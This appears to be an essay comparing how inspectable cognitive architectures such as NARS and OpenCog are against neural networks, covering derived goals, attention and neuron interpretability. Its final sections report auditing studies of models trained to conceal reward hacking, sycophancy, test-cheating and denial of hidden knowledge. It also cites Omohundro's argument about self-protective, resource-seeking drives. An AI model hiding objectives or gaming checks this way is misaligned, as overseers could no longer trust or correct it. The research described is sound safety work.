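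The complaint matters because changes in instrumental goals are usually harmless. A robot that seeks a key only to clean the floor will stop seeking it once the floor is clean. Wang distinguishes original goals from derived ones by where they came from, which doesn't determine how the system treats them afterwards. He claims that a system like NARS can end up treating a derived goal as an ultimate one. To defend the safety of a fixed goal system, Muehlhauser's side would need a design that prevents this and is still capable enough to be worth building.

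*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, considers an agent with a few fixed goals that works out the whole chain from action to goal every time it makes a decision, so that no intermediate step can acquire a value of its own. This prevents what the paper calls motivation drift, of which goal alienation is an example. But the agent needs far more computing time, because it predicts outcomes in full instead of relying on learned values. More seriously, this design exposes it to representation drift, in which its goal stays the same but its concepts change. An agent told to maximise diamonds might apply its definition wrongly after learning about quarks, and goals such as human happiness leave much more room for reinterpretation.

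Herd and colleagues think that the habit a ban would remove partly protects people from this. They describe a Christian who loses their faith but still believes it is worthwhile to help the poor. The motive outlasts the belief that justified it because it had become valuable in itself. Wang would call this an alienated goal, and most people would be glad of it. So a ban looks possible but would have serious drawbacks, which is a weaker conclusion than Wang's. It would also remove some of the stability that its supporters want.

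Wang does not think that alienation makes AI uncontrollable, because every alienated goal still came from a parent goal and a belief. People can therefore influence it by shaping the system's experience as well as its original goals. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Wang also replies to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that almost any advanced system would develop drives to protect itself and acquire resources. Wang agrees that it probably would, but points out that people also have goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs, and that other goals usually hold them back. He would therefore try to keep such goals from becoming dominant, rather than from forming.

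This reply weakens the case for written goals more than it might seem. If a robot's behaviour depends on its experience as much as on the goals its owners gave it, somebody has to choose and check that experience. Developers of neural networks have a similar job when they select training data, and it is hard to predict what a system will learn from a large body of experience. NARS is still easier to inspect afterwards, because people can read the beliefs and goals it has formed, but it has much less of an advantage when people try to predict what those will be.

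In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang infers from the limits on knowledge and resources that derived goals cannot be guaranteed to stay consistent with the original ones, except in very simple cases. This does not mean that inconsistency is common, and the paper does not show how often alienation would cause trouble. The way desire-values are calculated limits inconsistency to some extent, since a goal at the end of a long chain starts out weak and needs support from elsewhere. *OpenNARS for Applications*, by Hammer and Lofthouse, describes a version in which derived goals also lose priority over time, so a goal left over from a finished task would tend to fade unless the system kept deriving it.

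### OpenCog and its estimates of success

Goertzel's argument starts with how a system knows that it is achieving a goal. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he suggested eight top-level goals for an advanced OpenCog system. They included joy, growth, choice, self-preservation, human fulfilment and novelty (the amount of new information in what the system perceives, does and thinks).

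Novelty should be the easiest of these goals to define, because a programmer can write a mathematical formula for it. But the exact formula may take too long to calculate, so the system develops quicker approximations for particular situations. According to Goertzel, the system will pursue these approximations rather than the formula its programmers wrote. For example, a household robot might estimate novelty from how much its camera picture changes from one second to the next. This would work well while the robot was exploring a house, but it would also give a high score for sitting in front of a running washing machine, where the picture keeps changing.

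A bad approximation may also persist because OpenCog uses its current estimates to decide how much effort to put into improving them. Goertzel points out that a system could wrongly judge that it was experiencing novelty, and also judge that improving its formula would bring no novelty. Programmers could force it to spend a fixed amount of effort on improvements, but its current subgoals would still influence how it made them. The same could happen with a goal such as pleasing people, for which no exact formula exists to compare the estimate with.

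OpenCog also learns in the background, without any particular goal. It picks up new knowledge and forgets what seems unimportant, and Goertzel expects that this will sometimes take the system in unpredictable directions, including leading it to reinterpret its top-level goals. He would write most of those goals in ordinary language and tell the system not to obsess over the wording. He wants them to point OpenCog's development in a general direction, rather than determine what it does in the way that a thermostat's goal of keeping the temperature within set limits does. He calls them "initial seeds" around which the system forms goals of its own.

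Goertzel sees the flexibility that lets the system depart from its goals as an advantage, on balance. It should also let the system absorb human values from living and working with people, in more detail than any programmer could write down. He would even consider letting the system change its top-level goals. A highly advanced mind that had to keep goals written by much less advanced ones might develop elaborate ways around them, as people used birth control to get around the evolved goal of reproduction. His later paper, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024), recommends giving a system goals about its own goals, which favour stability or gradual change depending on the situation.

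OpenCog was only partly built when Goertzel wrote the 2015 essay, so he was predicting what the design would lead to. His optimism about human values is the less certain part of that prediction. The same mechanism could produce a good approximation of human fulfilment or a bad approximation of novelty, and he gives no test an engineer could use to determine which one a system had learned.

### What a complete list of current goals would miss

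These arguments show that the original goals do not fully determine behaviour. They alone do not show that written goals are useless to an auditor, because NARS also records the goals it derives. An engineer who reads only the input file will miss the robot's derived goal of holding the key, but one who lists all the robot's current goals will find "key in the gripper" near the top, with a high desire-value. A neural network that had acquired a preference for holding keys would have no such entry.

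If the engineer can print a complete and accurate list of goals at any moment, the first difficulty is deciding which desires to include. NARS attaches a desire-value to every event it represents, since any event might become a goal later. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) also describes storing several desires with the same content separately when they rest on different evidence, which helps show where the support for a goal comes from. A list of only the active goals would omit "robot at the desk" when it scored 0.095, even though one more small piece of evidence was enough to make the robot drive off. But a list of every desire would be about as long as the list of events in memory.

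A list of goals would also leave out learned rules. The version of NARS that Hammer and Lofthouse describe stores rules of the form "in situation *a*, operation *op* leads to *g*". If *g* becomes a goal, *a* has just occurred, and the rule is strong enough, the system can carry out *op* directly, without setting intermediate goals. Experience keeps changing the strength of these rules, so the same goal may lead to a different action later. Before it has any rules, the system makes random movements to find out what they do, and a list of goals would not explain those movements.

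Practice can remove intermediate goals. Wang describes how NARS joins operations that often succeed together into a single compound operation, which it can then run as a skill without reasoning through each step. The first time the robot fetches the key, the engineer could find goals for reaching the desk, holding the key and being at the door. After fifty trips, the list of goals might contain only having the door open. The engineer can still read the steps in memory, where they are stored as parts of the skill.

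Words on the list may also change their meaning. In NARS, a term's meaning consists of its relations to other terms in the system's experience, and these relations keep changing. If the robot learns from its owner that a floor with a rug over the stain counts as clean, the goal "kitchen floor clean" will keep its spelling and desire-value, but its meaning will have changed. To detect this representation drift, the engineer would have to read the beliefs that involve the goal's terms as well as the goal itself. OpenCog's approximations may be even harder to check. The engineer could find and read the program that estimates novelty, but to judge it they would have to compare it with the exact formula, which OpenCog stopped using because it took too long to calculate. They could still test the program on a few well-chosen cases, such as the washing machine.

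So an inspector would need the system's beliefs, rules and skills as well as the list of goals, and all of these are also named items that someone could print. But no printout of memory would show which items the system will use in the next few seconds, since it never has time for all of them.

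## How attention and drives decide which goal acts

Because computing time is limited, a stored goal affects behaviour only when the system selects it along with a belief or rule that links it to an action. OpenCog, NARS, LIDA and MicroPsi make this selection differently, but in all of them the result depends on numbers that are not part of any goal.

### OpenCog's economy of importance

Every atom in OpenCog has a long-term importance as well as a short-term one. The long-term importance governs whether the atom stays in the computer's working memory. *Economic Attention Networks* (Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to update both numbers by treating them as currencies. A central bank holds funds in both. When an atom is useful to a process such as the reasoner, the bank pays the atom wages. Any atom with more than a twentieth of the highest recent importance pays rent to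 the bank, and more important atoms pay more. If the total in circulation drifts too far from its normal range, the bank can also tax every atom by the same amount.

Because the total is normally fixed, one atom's gain must come from other atoms or from the bank. A goal can therefore lose influence without anyone changing it, just because other atoms have proved more useful to the system.

Atoms also pass some of their importance to other atoms along Hebbian links. A Hebbian link from atom A to atom B records how likely B is to be in the focus of attention when A is. The focus consists of the atoms whose importance is above a threshold, and in one version only these atoms can spread importance. Ikle’ and colleagues suggest that the reasoner should choose its next step at random, with better odds for steps whose atoms are important. In Goertzel and colleagues' overview of Hyperon, the flow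 of importance among subgoals determines which ones the system uses and which ones it forgets.

OpenCog could in principle calculate the best way to spread its attention, but *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) calls this "insanely expensive" and describes the spreading method as "a crude but cheap approximation". So OpenCog may neglect a goal because the approximation was poor, even when working on that goal would have been the best use of its time.

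### Two robots with the same goals and beliefs

Two hypothetical kitchen robots, A and B, have identical memories except for two importance values. Both have the goals "kitchen floor clean" and "battery charged", with a link from vacuuming to the first goal and a link from docking to the second. The links have the same truth-values in both robots. Robot B has just driven past its dock, which slightly raised the importance of charging.

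The numbers and rules here are illustrative and much simpler than OpenCog's. An item is in focus if its importance is above 35. In each cycle, all four items lose 3 importance as rent. The reasoner works on the goal in focus and its link, and each gains 6 as wages. The goal then passes 3 to its link. A robot acts as soon as one of its links rises above 35.

| Robot | Item | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
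|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goal: floor clean | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| A | Link: vacuum | 20 | 26 | 32 | **38** |
| A | Goal: battery charged | 34 | 31 | 28 | 25 |
| A | Link: dock | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| B | Goal: floor clean | 34 | 31 | 28 | 25 |
| B | Link: vacuum | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| B | Goal: battery charged | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| B | Link: dock | 20 | 26 | 32 | **38** |

After three cycles, robot A vacuums and robot B goes to its dock. An engineer who compared their goals and beliefs would find no difference. In each robot, the gap in importance between the two goals grew from 2 points to 11, because the goal in focus kept gaining points as wages while the other only lost points as rent. The robots' behavior also depends on the threshold. If it were 37, no goal would be in focus and neither robot would do anything.

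A controlled experiment outside these four designs shows a similar effect. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026) compares simulated agents that divide a fixed amount of attention among four channels. Two of the agents give 0.90 to one channel and 0.567 to each of the others, and differ only in which channel they favour. The one that favoured the wrong channel did worse than an agent that divided its attention evenly.

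### What happened when OpenCog ran

Researchers have tested OpenCog's attention system together with its reasoner, but only on small logic problems. *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues, 2014) reports tests on two standard problems. In the first, the system uses information about who smokes and who is friends with whom to estimate who is likely to get cancer. In the second, it sorts research papers into categories using their authors and citations. Attention added little on either problem. Harrigan and colleagues suspected it would help more if the system had to find the useful facts among many irrelevant ones.

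In *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*, Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) tested this by adding random smokers to the first problem, each with five friends. The reasoner took five steps per cycle, and surprising conclusions gained importance. As the number of irrelevant facts increased, the number of cycles it needed, averaged over 100 runs, stayed in roughly the same range. Without the attention system, the reasoner had the same facts and rules of logic but failed to find the right conclusions once there were an appreciable number of irrelevant facts. This is good evidence that attention can determine what a system concludes, but the problem was tiny and involved no competing goals and no actions.

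The team also capped the attention system's focus at 30 atoms, because with a fixed threshold it sometimes grew so large that reasoning became slow and noisy. They rebalanced rent and wages in every cycle because the system had been behaving erratically. An auditor of a working robot would need to know about settings like these, which a list of its goals wouldn't include.

These results come from the older OpenCog. In 2023 the Hyperon team still described moving the attention system to the new software as future work. iCog Labs' *metta-attention* repository is for rewriting the attention system in MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language.

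### Random draws in NARS

In each working cycle, NARS draws a concept from memory with a probability proportional to the concept's priority, according to Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence*. It then draws a task (a goal, a question or a new piece of information) and a belief from within that concept, also at random with a bias towards high priority, and applies whatever inference rules fit the pair. The system's beliefs determine which solutions it could reach in theory, and the priorities partly determine which of those it actually reaches and in what order.

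Suppose the locked-out robot believes that the key is on the desk, and that in each cycle it has a 10% chance of drawing the concept "key", then a 20% chance of drawing the goal of holding the key and a 20% chance of drawing the belief about the desk. It would then have a 0.4% chance per cycle of putting the goal and the belief together, so doing so would take 250 cycles on average. Someone who read both items in its memory might instead expect the robot to set off at once.

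Priorities also change constantly. Each item has a durability, which determines how slowly its priority decays, and a quality, which sets a minimum for that decay. A goal also loses priority as the system achieves it. In the design that Wang and colleagues describe, a goal with a priority of 0.9 that is 80% achieved drops to 0.18. A user can give a goal a high priority when entering it, but the system will revise that number many times. Even a constant priority would not guarantee a goal a fixed amount of time, because it only sets the goal's share relative to the system's other work.

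A random draw occasionally selects a low-priority item, which lets the system find out whether the item is useful. Wang and colleagues reject the simpler design of always processing the highest-priority item because low-priority items might then never be processed, even if the system had underestimated them through lack of knowledge.

The drawback is that identical robots can behave differently. If a robot has two goals with constant priorities of 0.6 and 0.4, and acts on whichever goal it draws three times first, it will act on the lower-priority goal 32% of the time. An engineer who always predicted the higher-priority goal would be wrong that often.

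Hammer and Lofthouse removed this lottery from OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS for practical use. ONA ranks events in a queue and processes those with the highest priority first. Each event loses priority after ONA uses it, which lets others move up. In one test, the system had to remove a screw without a screwdriver, which it could do by melting and reshaping a toothbrush. ONA consistently found this solution within 30 inference steps, while the earlier OpenNARS often needed 100,000 or more. Both versions use the same kind of logic, so most of the difference probably comes from how they select what to process. But Hammer and Lofthouse redesigned the whole control system, and the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from replacing the lottery.

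ONA's priorities follow a published formula, which makes them easier to check. The priority of a derived event is the product of four numbers: the priority of the event it came from, the relevance of the belief used, the strength of the conclusion, and a factor that penalises complex statements. A user's goal starts at 1. If the relevance is 0.8, the strength 0.9 and the complexity factor 0.5, a subgoal derived from it starts at 0.36. A further subgoal derived from that one with the same values starts at about 0.13. Every new input from the robot's sensors starts at 1, so frequent input in a busy room could delay a distant subgoal for a long time.

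The amount of processing time also affects which conclusions ONA can reach. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes a benchmark that loads statements into ONA, runs it for 20 cycles, and then asks a question. If ONA needs more than 20 cycles to derive a conclusion, it won't have that conclusion when the question is asked, even if all the premises are in memory.

### LIDA's competition for the broadcast

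Stan Franklin's group based LIDA on global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. In this theory, many unconscious processes compete, and the winner makes its contents available to the rest of the mind.

LIDA repeats a short cycle several times a second. It builds a model of its current situation from what it perceives and remembers. Small programs called attention codelets search this model, each for a particular kind of content. When a codelet finds such content, it combines that content with related items into a coalition, which has a level of activation. LIDA broadcasts the contents of the coalition with the highest activation to all its other modules. One of these modules, procedural memory, holds schemes that each consist of a context, an action and an expected result. The broadcast activates the schemes relevant to it, and another module selects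 one to carry out.

If the kitchen robot used this design, a coalition about crumbs on the floor might have an activation of 0.6 and a coalition about a ringing doorbell 0.7. LIDA would broadcast the doorbell coalition, which would recruit schemes for answering the door. The robot's dislike of crumbs would be just as strong as before, but it would not affect the robot's action in this cycle. Timing could also decide the outcome, because a broadcast can start as soon as one coalition passes a threshold, or when too long has passed since the last broadcast. A stronger coalition that formed slightly later would not be included in that broadcast.

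LIDA also learns from what it broadcasts. If the crumbs kept losing the competition for attention, the robot would learn little about them, and its long-term memory might contain no sign that it had ever noticed them. An engineer trying to find out why the floor was still dirty would need a log of the coalitions that lost.

Franklin's group has built software agents that run this cycle and compared their reaction times with those of people in simple laboratory tasks. These comparisons provide evidence about the cycle's timing. Since LIDA's motivational system has not yet been implemented, nobody has been able to measure how its feelings would affect the competition between goals.

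### Drives and modulators in MicroPsi

The further a need is from its target and the more weight it has, the stronger a MicroPsi agent's urge to satisfy it. Before choosing a motive to pursue, the agent also considers how likely it is to succeed and how soon it has to act.

In the earlier example, the robot had an energy level of 0.3 and a competence level of 0.8. With a target of 1 for both, the shortfalls are 0.7 and 0.2. Suppose the robot estimates a 50% chance of reaching its charger and a 90% chance of succeeding at a practice task that would restore its competence level. If we weight both needs equally, leave out time pressure, and multiply each shortfall by the chance of success, energy scores 0.35 and competence scores 0.18, so the robot should charge.

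The robot might not leave to charge if it is already practising. An agent that always followed its strongest motive could switch back and forth without finishing anything, so Psi theory adds a bonus, called the selection threshold, to the current motive. With the same drives and beliefs, the robot leaves to charge if the bonus is 0.1, which gives practice a score of 0.28, but keeps practising if the bonus is 0.2, which raises the score to 0.38.

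The selection threshold is one of several modulators, which are settings that change how the whole agent thinks. Another modulator, arousal, rises when needs become pressing and prepares the agent to act quickly. As arousal rises, it lowers a third, resolution, which controls how much detail the agent perceives and how thoroughly it plans. A calm robot with a low battery might compare three routes to the charger and notice a toy blocking the shortest one. An agitated robot with the same goal might consider only the shortest route and not notice the toy until hitting it. Modulators therefore affect which goal the agent chooses and can also change the facts and plans it has available when pursuing that goal.

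Dörner's group compared a simulated agent of this kind with people playing the same island survival game, and Bach ran several such agents in the simple simulations mentioned earlier. Such simulations can show whether the agents behave plausibly, but they don't test whether someone who reads an agent's drives and modulators can predict what it will do.

### Knowledge that no single atom states

Attention also makes OpenCog's memory harder to read, because some of what the system knows exists only as a pattern of activity. Ikle’ and colleagues store a memory by stimulating a set of atoms together, which strengthens the Hebbian links among them. Later, stimulating some of those atoms can bring the rest into focus. The memory is this tendency to become active together, and no atom in the set has to describe it.

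For example, the kitchen robot may have atoms for the doorbell, extra chairs, loud voices and crumbs under the dining table. After several dinner parties, these atoms are strongly linked. When the doorbell rings and someone brings in extra chairs, importance spreads to the atom for crumbs under the table, and the robot drives to the dining room before anyone has dropped any food. It behaves as if it knew guests were coming, but an engineer who searched its memory for "guests" or "party" would find nothing.

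*The General Theory of General Intelligence* gives such groups a role in OpenCog's working memory. When closely linked atoms become important together because the same process is using them, they form what the paper calls a local workspace. The links among them may also strengthen quickly while this lasts, so thinking about something can change the pattern.

In this respect OpenCog resembles a neural network. Ikle' and colleagues compare it to a Hopfield network, an early type of neural network that stores memories as stable patterns of activity, and say they could plausibly have called it "Economic Neural Networks". In their preliminary experiments it could hold about as many memories as a Hopfield network of the same size, but only when they tuned it so that each memory fitted into the focus of attention. However, they did not intend it as a model of the brain, and its atoms can have readable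 names, unlike the units in most neural networks. With those names, the engineer could look at the links around "crumbs under the table", find the doorbell and the chairs, and guess what connects them.

OpenCog's designers also have a partial remedy, called map formation. The system looks for prominent patterns of activity and creates a node for each, which its reasoner can then use like any other. This would give the robot's knowledge of dinner parties its own node. The engineer would still have to work out what that node meant from the atoms it stood for, and patterns that were not prominent enough would have no node.

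### Reading the numbers and predicting what follows

The designers can reply that importance values, priorities and modulators are explicit numbers. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022), which uses NARS to warn first responders of risks on the road, claims that every conclusion has a confidence and a priority attached, and that the derivation shows how the system reached its decision. MicroPsi has so few modulators that an engineer could put them all on one screen.

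This reply is correct for a single moment. If an engineer paused robot A at the start of the example, they would see a number next to each named goal, 36 for "floor clean" and 34 for "battery charged", and would know which goal the robot was working on. They could not learn this from a list of goals alone.

To predict what the robot will do next, the engineer also has to apply the update rules. This is easy with four items and fixed wages. But in OpenCog, wages depend on how useful each step of reasoning turns out to be, which the engineer can't know without doing the reasoning. The surest way to predict the system is then to run a copy of it, and the copy would also need the right inputs. If robot A drove past its dock after the first cycle and its charging goal gained 5 points, both goals would be in focus and the forecast in the table would no longer hold.

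Ikle’ and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, their update rules converge on a stable state, which could make the long-run outcome easier to predict. But the proof covers the importance of a single atom and leaves out the importance that atoms pass to one another, so it doesn't show how a large network would settle. A robot might also act long before its importance values stopped changing.

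AERA makes the source of its priorities clearer than OpenCog does. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) explains that AERA divides its work into jobs and ultimately derives each job's priority from the expected value of the system's goals, so its attention is "explicitly goal-driven". An engineer could therefore trace a job's priority back to a goal, whereas in OpenCog an atom may be important because of background activity that served no particular goal. Even in AERA, though, knowing why a job has priority now would not tell the engineer which job will have priority in ten seconds.

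Random selection makes decisions harder to predict but doesn't have to prevent an auditor from replaying them. To make debugging easier, Wang and colleagues chose to run OpenNARS 3.1.0 mainly as a single sequence of operations, so that it would repeat its behaviour exactly if it started with the same memory and received the same complete input. An auditor could also use this to replay a decision with one priority changed. To forecast future behaviour, the auditor could run many copies with different random draws and different plausible inputs. A forecast such as "the robot fetches the key first in 68% of runs" would be useful for planning, but it wouldn't establish what the robot will do on a particular occasion.

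Editing attention is also less reliable than reading it. If an engineer raised the priority of a neglected goal in NARS, the priority would decay again, and in OpenCog a goal with more importance would pay more rent. A lasting change might require different settings for decay, rent or the size of the focus. Wang and colleagues say that NARS's settings together determine the "personality" of a particular system. Changing one to help the charging goal could therefore alter how the robot treats all its other goals. They also say the control mechanism is still under study, so an engineer who had learned to predict one version of NARS might have to start again with the next.

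## The case that neural networks can be inspected as well

Derived goals, learned rules and attention make systems with written goals harder to inspect, which narrows their contrast with trained weights. The contrast would narrow further if people could read learned systems better than the designers of cognitive architectures assume.

### Whether the difficulty comes from the matrices or from the world

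In 2023, many AI safety researchers described neural networks as giant matrices that nobody could understand, and concluded that someone should build AI out of more legible parts. Others rejected that conclusion, arguing that general intelligence probably needs a huge number of simple, uniform, connected units. Every intelligent animal has a brain of this kind, and programmers spent decades on specialised software for vision, speech and translation before neural networks overtook it within a few years. These researchers also argued that systems of this type are easiest to study when they are built from matrix multiplication. A researcher can copy such a network and run it again on the same input. Brain cells fire at different times, and if a machine stored its weights as physical properties of its components, reading even one connection could take a great deal of work.

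The last step of their argument, which matters most for written goals, is that a language model is hard to read because it learned from nearly everything people have written, so it has to represent nearly everything people write about. In their view, any other system that predicted text equally well would have to represent the same things. As evidence that matrices don't prevent inspection, they pointed to small networks that researchers had fully explained, and to single neurons in larger networks that responded to subjects as abstract as Catholicism.

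If they are right, a knowledge graph with the abilities of a 2026 language model would be hard to read too. Suppose programmers wrote a chatbot by hand, with a chess program for chess, a rhyme checker for poems and a long list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If someone changed "Antarctica" to "Canada", penguins would start to appear in the chatbot's poems about Canada. The designers of cognitive architectures want to make this sort of correction possible. But the list of facts would be enormous, and nobody knows whether people could write such a program.

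The claim about intelligence is the weakest part of the argument. Other approaches have done badly so far, which is some evidence against them, but evolution proceeds by small changes and may have favoured networks of simple cells for reasons that don't apply to engineers. The argument also gives too little weight to structure, since a network might store its knowledge in a tangled form that is harder to read than the subject requires.

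The main reply is that the successes of interpretability research also support the case for systems with explicit goals. Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, compares this research to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the compiled file, and a neuron, or a direction among several neurons, corresponds to a variable. If researchers can turn a network into a readable program, then a readable program with the same abilities exists, and engineers could aim to write it directly.

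Defenders of neural networks answered that engineers might never find an explicit version of what a network does. Engineers can convert many networks into decision trees, which are long series of yes-or-no questions, without changing any of the outputs. Yet a method that tried to learn the tree directly might not succeed in any practical amount of time. The other side said that a decision tree was the wrong kind of translation, because they meant the procedure that the network actually carries out. Training had found that procedure blindly, they argued, so people who understood the problem should need less computation to find it. They cited chess, where programmers wrote rules for judging positions by hand, with reasonable success, until neural networks replaced those rules.

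One side assumes that most of the difficulty comes from the subject matter and that training has no practical alternative. The other assumes that interpretability will work well enough to reveal a readable program, and that people could have written that program themselves. Chess gives this second assumption some support, but it is a narrow field, and the hand-written rules lost even there.

Neither side's case settles the question for goals. A system's knowledge is hard to read because the world is complex, but a goal can be short even when achieving it takes vast knowledge. Some participants in the debate therefore wanted systems with readable goals kept separate from opaque models of the world. But a short goal such as "kitchen floor clean" gets its meaning from the system's model of the world, so what counted as clean would still depend on the opaque part.

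### How many meanings a neuron has

A network's structure can make it harder to inspect, depending partly on its neurons. A neuron in a language model takes in numbers from earlier layers and produces one number, its activation. If each neuron stood for one thing, an engineer could name the neuron, and the network would have something like OpenCog's labelled nodes.

For years most researchers thought inspecting neural networks was hopeless, because they kept finding neurons that responded to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image network, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition: a network with too few neurons for its concepts packs unrelated ones together where they rarely interfere. Researchers therefore began to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the first network's activity into a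 longer list of features with clearer meanings. This adds a step to the inspection, and the features only approximate the original activity.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence. From preliminary audits of an open language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so the difference between them reflects the methods as much as the networks.

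Cammarata thinks that many neurons that seem to mix subjects began with one subject and spread to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron responded to unrelated things. Because neurons can develop this way, the percentages depend on which responses an auditor counts. Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines, and whether it has one job or several depends on how many of the weak responses count. Cammarata warns against taking the 90% figure too precisely and calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company.

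In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran more exact tests on a related model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in the parts of the model they studied, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they examined. Given only the description, another model could predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison was random text. Passages written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

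Random text is an easy comparison, because a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. One neuron that is mostly about Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would be right nearly always, but auditors worry most about what a system does in rare situations.

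Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by a different route. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for two unrelated things, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". By this measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

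The John neuron has two meanings if we look at its inputs and one if we look at its output. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria for a unit with a single meaning, such as firing on a coherent set of inputs or playing one causal role, and points out that a unit can meet one and fail another. Cammarata's 90% and Shone and Dunlap's 1% therefore shouldn't be read as measurements of the same quantity.

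Legible neurons would also help researchers trace which parts of a network led to an output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used neurons for this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and found that they give as compact an account of a model's computation as features from sparse autoencoders. But such a trace can still be very long. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep at each step for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per label, reading the labels of the neurons behind a single word would take more than three days.

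Older evidence also counts against explaining networks through single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, directions that combine many neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. Cammarata attributes much of the messiness in early networks to design faults that later networks don't share, so the AlexNet result may not apply to current models. It still shows that a network can work well without readable neurons.

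All these figures also depend on the texts researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) calls for the same tests on gibberish, on patterns the model has never seen, and on prompts written to make it misbehave. A label that is accurate on ordinary text might fail on these inputs, where an auditor would most need it to be accurate.

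Even a perfectly labelled neuron is closer to a concept, such as "crumbs", than to a goal. A method from Anthropic, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), comes a little nearer to showing what a model is working on. It identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at each moment, including some that never appear in its answer. The paper relates these concepts to the theory of consciousness that Franklin's group used for LIDA. The method's output is more like a log of LIDA's broadcasts than a list of desires.

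### Games in which auditors look for hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a language model they had trained to pursue reward hacking (scoring well in ways its developers didn't intend) and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found the hidden objective.

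Games like this are expensive, and nobody can play the same one twice. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and gave it many more models to examine. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into four copies of an open model, one for each combination of two methods for teaching the behaviour and two for teaching the model not to admit it. This made 56 models.

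The investigator chatted with each model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the success rates for chat alone and for some of the tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
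| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the auditor supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked by putting the model in unusual situations where its training to keep secrets had less effect, without looking inside it. For example, some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the investigator had one of these models write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the investigator something to test.

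Tools that read or changed the models' internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. They made the investigator slightly worse on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained more thoroughly to keep their secrets. One reason is that the investigator could see evidence and fail to follow it up. For example, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. A sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

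Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that questioning worked better than reading internals, although reading internals consistently helped in their experiments. They trained one model to answer as if it knew the user was a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. While the model refused to answer, the activity in its middle layers contained strong signals related to "female". But writing the first few words of a confession and letting the model finish the sentence was more effective. Their auditors, which were small language models, also knew what kind of secret to look for, an advantage that a real auditor would lack.

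Neurons may be more useful when an auditor can compare two versions of a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had added. This comparison wouldn't help with an objective that the original already had.

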